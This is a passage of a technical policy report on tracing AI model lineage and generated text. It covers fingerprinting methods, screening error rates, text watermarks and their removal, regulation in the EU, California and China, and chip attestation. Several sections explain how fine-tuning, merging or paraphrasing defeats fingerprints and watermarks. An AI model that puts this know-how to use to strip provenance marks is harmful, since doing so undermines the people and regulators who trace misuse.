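| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.37 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 |

Ordinary fine-tuning leaves much more overlap than the second row suggests. Two Qwen models scored 0.76 and 0.81 against their chat versions. But two models with no weights in common can score higher than a parent and child, as the first row shows.

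Because the ranges overlap, Wu and colleagues ranked possible parents instead of setting a cut-off for individual pairs. They ranked 33 candidates for each of five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true parent came first once and second four times. A ranking always puts some model first, even when the true parent isn't among the candidates. When they removed the true parent from the list, another model from the same developer came first in all five cases.

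### Planted fingerprints

A developer can plant a fingerprint by training a model to give a set reply to secret prompts. A tester can later send these prompts to a suspect model and count the set replies. The test works through an ordinary chat interface, and an unrelated model is very unlikely to give them by chance.

*DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprint made by planting a reply meant to appear only when a prompt combines a particular style, such as Shakespearean English, with a hidden cue in the wording. The reply appeared by accident on three of 10,000 ordinary prompts. Further fine-tuning weakened the fingerprint unpredictably, leaving between 34% and 98% of the secret prompts working. When the researchers merged a fingerprinted model with another in equal shares, 87–100% still worked. When the fingerprinted model's share was 30%, between 0% and 100% worked, depending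 on the model and the merging method.

Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *KinGuard*, trained models on more than 300 short stories about two invented families. The tester gives a model the beginning of a story and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. After fine-tuning, the scores ranged from 62% to 100%. Guessing would give a score of 50%, and a model that had never seen the stories scored 55%, so the lowest scores are weak evidence of parentage.

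Published survival rates for planted fingerprints don't transfer well from one test to another. *DNF* and *KinGuard*, which have the same lead author, both tested an older secret-prompt method. Its fingerprints survived fine-tuning completely on a Mistral model in *DNF* but disappeared completely from two Llama models in *KinGuard*.

Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *From Bits to Beliefs*, spread a fingerprint across a model's answers to 192 ordinary questions, so that identification doesn't depend on any single reply. Each question has two acceptable answers, and they edited the model to switch its preference on about half the questions. A secret key translates the answers into a 64-bit code with enough redundancy to correct many errors. They recovered the code from three models after every kind of fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantisation they tried.

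Their method requires the developer to register the key with a trusted timestamping service before publishing the model. Otherwise, a claimant could question any model first, then choose a key that translates its answers into the claimant's own name. A court would have reason to ask for similar proof with any planted fingerprint. A developer who reveals the prompts to prove a claim in public also shows everyone which prompts to block.

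### What survives each kind of change

The scores below come from different tests, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows. A dash means no usable result.

| Method | Unrelated models | After fine-tuning | After compression | After merging | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight comparison | 0.03 | 0.93–1.00, but about 0.5 after very long training | 0.02–0.03 if pruned | – | Nothing to compare with the teacher |
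| Trajectories | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.88 quantised, 0.91 pruned | 0.81 | Family recognised |
| Refusal vectors | About 0 | 0.68–0.93 | 0.97–0.99 quantised, about 0.3 pruned | 0.67–0.79 | 0.53–0.63 against other models with the same base |
| *TokenPrint* | 0.22 | 0.76–0.81 | 0.82–0.92 quantised | – | 0.39 against the starting model |
| Secret prompts (*DNF*) | 0% | 34–98% | – | 87–100% in equal shares | – |
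| Coded questions (Hong and colleagues) | Not matched | Code recovered | Code recovered | Code recovered | – |

Quantisation lowers refusal-vector and *TokenPrint* scores less than fine-tuning does, but lowers trajectory scores more. Pruning eliminates the match in direct weight comparison and greatly weakens refusal-vector matches, but trajectory matches mostly survive. Deliberate attempts to remove a fingerprint can defeat some methods completely and weaken others, though this sometimes makes the model less capable. The absence of a match therefore doesn't prove that a model wasn't derived from the suspected parent.

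### Why distillation is the hardest case

The last column of the table is easy to misread because a distilled model can have two sources, the model whose weights its developer started from and the teacher whose outputs it learned from. DeepSeek's R1 students started from Qwen or Llama weights, and these starting models were the parents Wu and colleagues looked for. A tester who finds Qwen weights in such a model learns nothing about its teacher.

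The student inherits no weights from the teacher, so a tester can look only for similar behaviour. But models can also behave alike because their developers used the same data. Wu and colleagues compared models that several organisations had trained separately on the Pile, a public collection of text. After correcting for overlap that doesn't depend on the question, the models' similarity scores with one another were 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no known connection, even though one of the models had a different architecture. In another experiment, the resemblance appeared after less than 1% of training, when the models could answer hardly any of the factual questions.

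The same team also looked for the teacher directly by measuring how often 13 models gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1. Two of the R1 students agreed on 85% of prompts, but two Qwen3 models, which are not R1 students, agreed on 86%, and InternLM, another Chinese model, on 85%. As a group, the students did not stand out from the other models.

One comparison did show an effect of the teacher. The student that started from Llama agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, compared with 69% for Llama itself. A tester who knows the starting model can look for a shift towards the suspected teacher, but this evidence comes from a single pair, and an outsider often doesn't know which model a developer started from.

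A planted fingerprint could provide much better evidence. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, trained models to use particular sentence structures when drawing conclusions in mathematics or medicine. They report that a student model trained on such a model's answers learned these structures even when only 5% of its training data came from the chosen subject. Other models are unlikely to share a secret pattern unless they were also trained on the marked answers.

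### The accusation against six Chinese firms

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to CyberScoop, the agencies describe billions of tokens spread over millions of requests. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists the models each company targeted and explains how it disguised its requests. China rejected the claims the next day (Associated Press, 2026).

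Earlier accusations also relied on evidence about requests. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had accused Chinese firms earlier that year.

Request records can show that someone collected a model's answers in bulk. Linking the accounts to a company takes further evidence, such as payment details or network addresses, and disguised requests make that harder. Even a firm link doesn't show that the company trained a particular model on the answers, though internal training records or an employee's testimony could. A natural fingerprint would add only a little evidence, because Chinese and American developers train on much of the same public text, including text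 that people generated with American chatbots and posted online.

The agencies' broadest claim, that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", is even harder to test. Request logs show how much a company collected, and fingerprints show how closely its model resembles another, but neither measures how much of the model's ability came from the teacher. To measure that, researchers would have to train a comparable model without the collected answers.

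If the six companies only trained their models on text generated by American models, the accusation could be true, but their models would not be derivatives under Chang and colleagues' definition. A rule against unauthorised distillation therefore shouldn't depend on proof of lineage.

### Screening two million models

Suppose researchers find a backdoor in a popular model, and Hugging Face wants to find all its undocumented descendants among the roughly 2 million models it hosts. If there are 500 descendants and a fingerprinting test finds 95% of them, it will find 475. If the test has a 1% false positive rate, it will also flag about 20,000 unrelated models, so only about one flagged model in 43 will be a real descendant.

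| False positive rate | Unrelated models flagged | Share of flagged models that are real descendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 200 | 70% |
| 0.001% | 20 | 96% |

A platform that planned to remove every flagged model would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001%. If staff checked each match by hand first, 0.01% might be good enough.

Screening is harder still if officials don't know which parent to look for. Cisco's database contains about 150 base models. If each comparison had a 1% chance of a false match and the errors were independent, 78% of unrelated models (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰) would match at least one of them. To keep the overall rate of false matches at 1%, the rate for each comparison would have to be about 0.007%.

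The experiments are too small to show that natural fingerprints come close to these rates. Cisco's test made one false match in 56 unrelated pairs, a rate of 1.8%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 10%. Tang and colleagues' trajectory method made no false matches in 672 pairs. As a rule of thumb, when a test makes no errors in *n* trials, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 0.45%. A rate of 0.45% would still mean 9,000 false matches on Hugging Face. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 unrelated pairs without an error. Some of those pairs should come from developers who used similar data, because their models are the most likely to be falsely matched.

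Testers can calculate the error rate of some planted fingerprints instead of relying only on experiments. Hong and colleagues' method divides the 192 questions into 24 groups of eight. If all the answers are clear, a match requires at least 16 groups with no mistakes. An unmarked model has about a 1 in 256 chance of getting a whole group right, so its chance of matching is far below one in a trillion. A platform could screen millions of models this way with almost no false matches, but it would find only descendants of models whose developers had planted a fingerprint before release.

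For models without planted fingerprints, a platform could screen every model with a test that needs little compute, then run a different test on the matches. If each test had a 1% error rate and their errors were independent, the two together would flag about 200 unrelated models, compared with 20,000 for one test alone. In practice the second test would rule out fewer false matches, because the models wrongly matched by the first would be unusually similar to the suspected parent, and shared training data could cause errors in both tests.

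Testing one suspect is much easier, because the investigator already has a reason to suspect it. The calculation is

odds after a match = odds before × (share of real descendants matched / false positive rate)

In the screening example, the odds that a random model is a descendant are about 1 to 4,000. A match from a test that finds 95% of descendants and has a 1% false positive rate raises those odds to about 1 to 42. The starting odds may be higher if a company releases a model without naming a parent and an outsider notices that it has the same unusual parameter count as another developer's model, as happened with HUMAIN M3. If an investigator judges the odds of descent in such a case to be even before running the same test, a match raises them to 95 to 1, or a probability of about 99%.

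## Watermarks in model outputs and model weights

A fingerprint test requires a suspect model, but investigators often have only a text, such as a batch of fraudulent emails, and want to know which model wrote it. A *watermark* can sometimes identify the model. It is a statistical pattern in the model's wording that readers don't notice but that someone with a secret key can measure. Unlike a planted fingerprint, which appears only in answers to secret prompts, a watermark is present in nearly everything the model writes.

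### The green-list method

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known watermark in 2023. It adds a few operations between the scoring and the draw:

1. The software feeds the secret key and the last few tokens into a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input.
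2. The function picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ, as the *green list* for this step. The remaining tokens are red.
3. The software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model draws the next token as usual.

The green list changes with the preceding tokens, so the model doesn't favour the same words throughout. A bonus of 2.3 raises the odds of a green token against a red one about tenfold (e^2.3). If "big" and "large" were equally likely and only "large" is green, the model will now write "large" 91% of the time. But if a red token had a 99.9% probability, the model will still choose it about 99% of the time. The watermark is therefore faint in computer code and short factual answers, where few tokens are likely at each step.

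To check a text, a detector with the key works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

### How much text the test needs

In a text without the watermark, tokens land on the green list only by chance, a share γ of the time. If *g* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. About one in 32,000 unmarked texts reaches z = 4.

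Suppose γ is 0.25 and 40% of a marked text's tokens are green. A 100-token passage has 40 green tokens instead of the expected 25, the standard deviation is 4.33, and z is about 3.5. Rearranging the formula gives the length at which z reaches a chosen value:

*T* = z² × γ(1 − γ) / (green share − γ)²

For z = 4 this is 16 × 0.1875 / 0.15², or about 133 tokens (roughly 100 English words). If later training weakens the watermark so that only 30% of tokens are green, the same test needs 16 × 0.1875 / 0.05², or 1,200 tokens. The excess of green tokens has fallen to a third, so the test needs nine times as much text.

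A watermark therefore has its own detectability threshold, measured in length of text. Currie's distinction between the critical level and the detection limit applies here too. At a 40% green share, the average marked text just reaches the critical level at 133 tokens, so the test misses about half of marked texts of that length. To miss only 5%, it needs about 290 tokens at a 40% share and about 2,500 at 30%. A moderator can't reliably test a 60-word post even at a 40% share.

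A looser cut-off needs less text but produces more false positives. Most studies use a false positive rate of 1%, which corresponds to z = 2.33 and reduces the text needed from 133 tokens to 45. Among a million texts written by people, that cut-off would wrongly flag 10,000, compared with about 30 at z = 4. As with fingerprints, false matches become more common if investigators have to try many developers' keys.

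The formula also assumes that each token is independent evidence. A phrase that appears five times produces the same green lists each time, so a well-designed detector counts it only once.

Testing a whole model is easier than testing a single post, because the tester can generate as much text as the test needs. Even a green share of 26% would reach z = 4 after 30,000 tokens. The main uncertainty is then whether unrelated models really average 25%, since a small background bias would look the same as a weak watermark.

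### Watermarks added by the generating software

Companies that run their own models already watermark text on a large scale. Google has marked text from its Gemini chatbot with SynthID-Text since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after 2 August would carry a watermark based on the same method, and that users could not switch it off. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens, uses a key to give each a number, and picks one through a knockout contest that favours higher numbers. In one setting, this leaves the probabilities for any single answer unchanged.

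Many users objected that the watermark would spoil the model's output, especially code. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the published version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. On prose, its effect was no larger than that of rerunning the model with a different random seed. On code, it lowered the share of correct answers by at most three percentage points on one model and by too little to measure on the other, but the detector did hardly better than chance.

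These results are for the published method, and nobody outside Google or Anthropic can check how the companies have configured it. The keys are a particular concern because a company that gave each customer a different one could find out who had generated a text by checking which key matched. Anthropic says its watermark can't be traced to a person, organisation or conversation. Nemecek and colleagues note that no outside test could confirm or refute this, and recommend accredited audits.

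None of this applies to open-weight models. The green-list rule is part of the program that samples tokens, not the model, and anyone who downloads the weights runs their own copy of that program. A developer can ship a watermarking program with the weights but can't make anyone use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* makes the same point about every safeguard outside the model, including filters on its inputs and outputs.

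The one exception is an open-weight model that a company offers as an online service. An ordinary watermark works there because the company controls the program and its customers have no access to it.

### Watermarks built into the weights

To mark text from a model that other people run, a developer has to change the weights so that the model favours certain tokens by itself. Developers have two main ways to do this.

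The first is *watermark distillation*. The developer runs a model with a green-list watermark and trains a copy to imitate its marked probabilities. The copy then produces more green tokens without special software. The training takes a lot of data and computing power.

The second way is to edit the weights directly. Unremovable adds random numbers to the model's final layer, so that the model favours the same set of tokens in every context. GaussMark adds a little random noise to some of the weights, then tests whether a text is more probable with the noise than without it. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) also changes the final layer, but so that the model favours one of several green lists depending on the context. Passages with similar meanings tend to get the same list.

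The *OpenStamp* detector compares how probable a text is under the watermarked model and under the original. The developer has to keep the original weights secret, because anyone with both versions could work out the watermark. The method therefore cannot be used for models that are already public, and only the developer can run the test or offer it to others.

Bakshi and colleagues generated 200-token texts with watermarked versions of Llama 2 7B and measured their quality by *perplexity*, which is how poorly a second model predicts the text. At a perplexity of about 13 and a 1% false positive rate, *OpenStamp* detected at least 99.9% of the marked texts. At similar quality, Unremovable detected about 87%, and GaussMark and distillation detected 45–55%. Stronger settings improve detection for these other methods but make the text worse. *OpenStamp* had no statistically significant effect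 on the model's scores in three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

*OpenStamp*'s false positive rate is less certain than it looks because its score, unlike the count of green tokens, has no known distribution that holds for all unmarked text. The usual score depends on who or what wrote the text, and Bakshi and colleagues set their cut-offs using text from existing collections, not text from other models. A regulator would have to measure how unmarked text scores for each kind of text, as fingerprint testers have to do with unrelated models.

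### Survival after release

The table gives the share of marked texts that each method detected at a 1% false positive rate. The last row comes from *MarkTune* (2025), which describes another way of building a watermark into the weights. That row isn't directly comparable with the others because the settings differed.

| Method | As released | Fine-tuned, news text | Fine-tuned, answers to instructions | Quantised to 8 bits | Merged |
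|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenStamp* | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% | – |
| Unremovable | 99% | 97% | 71% | 99% | – |
| Distillation | 99% | 95% | 9% | 99% | – |
| GaussMark | 85% | 78% | 30% | 84% | – |
| *MarkTune* | 96% | – | – | 75% | 58% |

Quantisation barely affected detection in the first four rows but cut *MarkTune*'s detections by a fifth. Pruning a fifth of the weights lowered *MarkTune*'s detection rate to 84%.

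The two fine-tuning columns come from the same models, which Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned on a set of instructions and answers. The watermark stayed strong when these models continued news articles but faded when they answered instructions. Fine-tuning evidently overwrites the watermark mostly in the kind of text that the new training covers. An investigator is likely to encounter that kind of text, because people fine-tune a model for the tasks they plan to use it for.

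Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, saw much heavier losses. They distilled a green-list watermark into Llama 3.1 8B and then fine-tuned the model on mathematics, German or French. Detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the subject of the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other subjects. The worked example gives a similar loss: in a 200-token text, a fall in the green share from 40% to 30% would cut detection at 1% false positives from 99% to about 26%. Bakshi and colleagues, however, found a distilled watermark in 95% of news texts after fine-tuning, so how much survives depends on the model, the data and probably the amount of training.

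Merging models takes little compute and is popular, with more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. Averaging a marked model with an unmarked one dilutes the watermark, even if nobody intends to remove it. Scharff and colleagues therefore changed the distillation. At each training step, they blended the current weights with the original unmarked ones in a random proportion and trained the model so that the blend would still produce marked text. Before merging, this watermark was as easy to detect as one from ordinary distillation. After merging with one common method, detection was 25 percentage points higher on average, and up to 51 points higher, than with ordinary distillation.

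They also merged two fine-tuned versions of the same marked model, one trained on German and one on mathematics. With ordinary distillation, the watermark was not reliably stronger in the merged model than in its parents. With the new training, it was always easier to detect in the merged model than in either parent. Each fine-tune had weakened the watermark in its own way, and averaging the two models probably halved both sets of changes while keeping what the parents shared.

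This is encouraging, but it helps the watermark survive merging, not fine-tuning, which had already caused most of the damage. A regulator could reasonably expect to detect such a watermark in unmodified and compressed copies of a model, and in some merged ones. Its absence would be very weak evidence that a model is not a fine-tuned copy.

### Models trained on watermarked text

A watermark can also leave a trace in models trained on the marked text. That text contains slightly more green tokens than ordinary text, so the new model learns to prefer them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this trace *radioactivity* and shows that researchers can tell with high confidence whether someone fine-tuned a model on marked text, whereas training on unmarked text is hard to detect in realistic conditions.

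The most sensitive test requires the suspect model's weights and some of the marked text. The tester runs the text through the model, records the most likely token predicted at each position, and uses the key to count how many of these predictions are green. For a model that was not trained on watermarked text, about a quarter should be green by chance (with γ = 0.25), so the same z formula applies. With 100,000 predictions, a green share of 25.55% is enough to reach z = 4.

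Such a sensitive test can also easily give false positives. The model may have copied a phrase from earlier in the passage it is reading, which isn't evidence about its training, so testers shouldn't count repeated phrases. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) points out that the formula holds only if the marking software favoured green tokens one at a time. If the software chose among longer passages instead, it would tend to keep those in which the most natural next word happened to be green. A model that never trained on the text also predicts natural words, so it would look as if it had.

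*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) reports that the strength of the trace depends on the share of green tokens in the text, the share of marked text in the training data, the size of the model and the method of fine-tuning. The paper tests whether a model has trained on the questions in a public AI benchmark by marking those questions in advance. Publishers could mark their own text in a similar way to check whether a model has trained on it.

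Radioactivity could supply some of the evidence missing from accusations of distillation by showing that a company trained on the answers it collected. It would work only for answers that were watermarked when collected, which excludes anything collected from Claude models released before August 2026. Watermarked text also spreads across the public web, so a developer who never queried Gemini or Claude may pick up a faint trace of their watermarks. An accuser would need to show that the trace is stronger than ordinary web data would produce.

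### Whether anyone can make a permanent watermark

A *strong* watermark is one that nobody can remove without making the text worse. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold. One is that the person trying to remove it can judge whether an altered text is still a good answer. The other is that small alterations often preserve quality, and that enough of them can turn one good answer into practically any other.

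The argument then depends on the false positive rate. A useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so only a small share of all possible good answers can count as marked. After enough alterations, the text is close to a random choice among the good answers, so it is almost certainly unmarked. The person making the alterations doesn't need to know the key or even the type of watermark.

Both assumptions seem reasonable for an essay, which has many good versions. They are less plausible for a text with few acceptable versions, although such a text can't carry much of a watermark. The first assumption also becomes easier to meet as AI models get better at judging writing. But the proof shows only that removal is eventually possible, not that it is quick or takes few resources.

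Christ and colleagues, who developed Unremovable, proved a seemingly opposite result. Their watermark can't be removed without spoiling the text, under certain assumptions about how little the adversary knows. The two proofs are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the adversary's knowledge. Bakshi and colleagues doubt that Unremovable's assumptions hold in practice, since a watermark that favours the same tokens everywhere is vulnerable to reverse engineering.

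Defenders of watermarks reply that most people who use AI text will never try to remove the watermark. The UK AI Security Institute considers watermarks valuable for studying how AI-generated content spreads, including content from open-weight models. Watermarks could still show which models spammers prefer even if only careless users leave them in place.

The reply is now weaker. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, a tool advertised as removing the watermark had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Ordinary fine-tuning and merging of open-weight models can also erase a watermark by accident. The reply applies to people who run a marked model unchanged, but hardly to the many derivatives.

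### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, so the grace period has just ended.

The duty to mark outputs applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, and not to models themselves. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an open-source licence doesn't exempt a system. Someone who publishes only a component, such as model weights, doesn't have to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it. A company that builds a chatbot on those weights and offers it in the EU under its own name is a provider and has to mark the chatbot's output.

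This division is practical because the company running the chatbot controls the generating software and can use an ordinary watermark. But the division leaves out people who run downloaded weights on their own computers. The developer had no duty to build in a watermark, and a private user who writes posts with the model has probably not placed any system on the market. Some cases will be borderline, such as a download that bundles the weights with a simple chat program.

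The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must add both signed metadata and a watermark to images, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which is required for free-form text longer than 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, the average z is 4.9 if 40% of tokens are green and 1.6 if 30% are. The code acknowledges that text watermarks may be unreliable, and lets signatories restrict the detector to verified experts such as researchers, fact-checkers and police.

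The Commission's guidelines exempt source code, translations and short outputs from the marking requirement, according to Reed Smith. In most of these cases, a watermark would be weak or would annoy users.

An early draft of the code asked more of open-weight developers, suggesting that they build marks into the weights during training, as JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports. The final version only encourages developers to watermark at the level of the model and to provide a detector before release. For open-source systems and models, it is enough to warn users in the documentation against removing metadata markings. A binding rule would have been hard to enforce because fine-tuning badly damages current watermarks. *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* (2025) found that no existing method met all four of the Act's criteria (effectiveness, reliability, robustness and interoperability).

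The code does address the problem of not knowing which key to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a public signpost in the content that indicates which detector to use. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the part for providers, including Meta, Mistral, Google and OpenAI, all four of which publish open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have not signed, have the same legal duties for any system they offer in the EU but would have to show compliance another way.

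### California

California's 2024 AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must offer a free detection tool and put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio. The Act doesn't require a watermark in text. An October 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

From 1 January 2027, the amendment bars sites that offer model weights or source code for download, such as Hugging Face, from knowingly offering a generative AI system that doesn't include the required disclosures. The EU's rules put no such duty on hosting platforms. The ban also appears to affect small developers, since a host could have to refuse an image generator however few users it has.

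The word "knowingly" limits the ban's effect. A platform that receives an image model whose page is empty may not know whether the model's output carries a disclosure, and the ban alone gives it little reason to find out. Text-only models are probably unaffected.

Under the Act, a covered company that licenses its system must also require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add disclosures, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled that ability. Losing the licence is a real threat to a commercial partner, but the developer may not know whom to notify if someone downloaded the weights anonymously.

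### China

China's labelling rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover online services that generate content for the public in China, and require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text or a spoken notice. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that the content is synthetic, along with the service's name or code and a reference number. The rules encourage digital watermarks but don't require them. A user can ask for content without the visible or audible label, but the service must then explain the user's duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

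A company such as DeepSeek, which runs a chatbot and publishes weights, must label what the chatbot produces. The rules place no comparable duty on other people who generate text with the published weights, unless they offer a service of their own. But anyone who posts AI-generated content online must declare it, and the rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell readers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the uploader has declared the content AI-generated, they describe it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI-generated content. This last category can include unmarked text from an open-weight model, but the platform then has to guess from style and can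 wrongly flag text that people wrote themselves.

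## Hardware attestation of the chips that run models

*Hardware attestation* is a signed statement from a chip that it is genuine and is running particular software. Chipmakers developed it for customers who rent computers and don't fully trust the owner, and some researchers and legislators now want to use it to enforce rules on AI. A fingerprint or watermark may have disappeared by the time anyone tests a model or its text, but attestation doesn't depend on either, because the chip produces a new statement on request.

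### How a chip proves what it is running

Suppose a hospital rents a server and wants proof that it is running the exact model that a regulator approved.

1. The maker builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check the chip's signatures with the public key, but only the chip can make them.
2. When the server starts, the hardware calculates a *hash* of the software it loads. A hash works like the checksums that identify exact copies of a model.
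3. The hospital sends a *challenge*, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the hash together and returns them.
5. The hospital checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the reply contains its own random number, and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

Without the challenge, the server's owner could record one good reply, switch to different software and keep sending the recording.

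The hash in step 2 usually covers the programs that start the server but not the model's weights, which load later. The approved program therefore has to hash the weights file and stop if the hash is wrong. The owner could also forward the challenge to another server that does run the approved program. To prevent this, the approved program creates an encryption key and includes the public half in the signed reply. The hospital then encrypts its patients' records with that key so that only that program can read them.

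The server's owner must also be unable to change the software after the check. Chips prevent such changes through *confidential computing*, which encrypts memory in use and detects tampering with it. In a server with AI chips, the main processor and the AI chips each produce a signed report (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

### What a matching hash shows

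A successful check shows that the approved software ran on a genuine chip. It provides no information about other copies of the model, and it does not show that the model is safe, since an approved model with an undiscovered backdoor would pass every time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical, the SS-25. This test was more informative than a model's hash because the neutron pattern depended on the warheads, which differed between the two missiles, while a hash has no such connection to what a model can do.

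Any edit to a model's weights changes their hash, so attestation can confirm that a server is running a model on an approved list but can't identify an unlisted model as a derivative of a known one. For the same reason, a list of banned hashes would be nearly useless, and an approved list needs a separate entry for every quantised version.

Fingerprinting tolerates small changes to a model, so it could complement attestation. When a company submits a derivative for approval, the regulator could use fingerprinting to test whether it came from the claimed parent, then add its exact hash to the list. Attestation could then confirm with little effort that a hospital's supplier was using the version the regulator had examined.

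Attestation can't cover model weights once they are on someone else's computer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, propose building control into the model itself, so that it gives good answers only to prompts its owner has authorised. They note that an ordinary check wrapped around the model would fail because anyone with the weights could delete it. They also prove that no scheme of this kind is perfectly secure against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers.

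### Which models need chips that support attestation

How much of the open-weight population attestation could cover depends largely on memory:

memory for the weights (bytes) = number of parameters × bits per weight / 8

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs 15 GB. One with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs 1,000 GB. The table applies the formula to three open-weight models. The last column assumes an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip with 183 GB of usable memory.

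| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Smallest suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | One consumer graphics card |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 229 billion | 8 | 229 GB | Two B200s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | Six B200s |

A gaming card with 24 or 32 GB of memory has room for Nemotron 3 Nano and the conversation it is processing. Consumer cards don't offer this kind of attestation, and millions of people own them. Kimi K2.5 would normally run on a server with eight data-centre chips, which a company or university probably bought from a known supplier. Attestation can therefore cover Kimi K2.5 far more easily than Nemotron 3 Nano.

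Memory overstates the difference, though. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so a server with no AI chips but 1 TB of ordinary memory, read at 500 GB per second, could generate up to about 15 tokens per second (500 / 32). That is fast enough for one person but far too slow for a service with thousands of users. Because a large model can run without AI chips at this small scale, attestation is better suited to large services than to large models.

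Owners of chips that support attestation can also leave it switched off. A government could require them to turn it on, but would first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the rest could probably be traced too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those chips could fill 125,000 eight-chip servers, and each server could hold a copy of Kimi K2.5 if its chips had as much memory as a B200.

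Data centres also have a detectability threshold. Satellites reliably reveal sites with about 10,000 H100 chips, the generation before the B200, because these sites draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. At 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed to break an AI agreement falls, finding hidden chips is the part of the agreement that would fail first.

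### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company that sells confidential computing, ran the same models with and without it on one server with eight B200s. They did not test whether it was secure or how long attestation took.

| Work | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model, well configured | B200 | 1–3% |
| Running a model, unsuitable software or workload | B200 | 30–40% |
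| Training on eight chips | B200 | 10–13% |
| Running a model, 2025 test | H100 | 4–8% |

The last row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), which found that the loss shrank as the chip handled more requests at once.

The chips calculate at nearly full speed with the protection on. The delay comes from encrypting the traffic between chips and the commands sent by the main processor. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer, so software that sends many small commands slows down a lot. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, a step with about 180 separate commands took 2.4 times as long under protection, but only 4% longer when the software sent the whole step as one package. Training is slower because the chips constantly exchange results, which must be encrypted.

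Attestation is therefore practical for a service to offer, but customers can't always get it. *Beyond Training* reports that Google and Amazon rent out computers with confidential computing, but that neither offers it through the services that most customers use to query a model.

### Nvidia's checks on location

Governments have so far shown more interest in where chips are than in what they run. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

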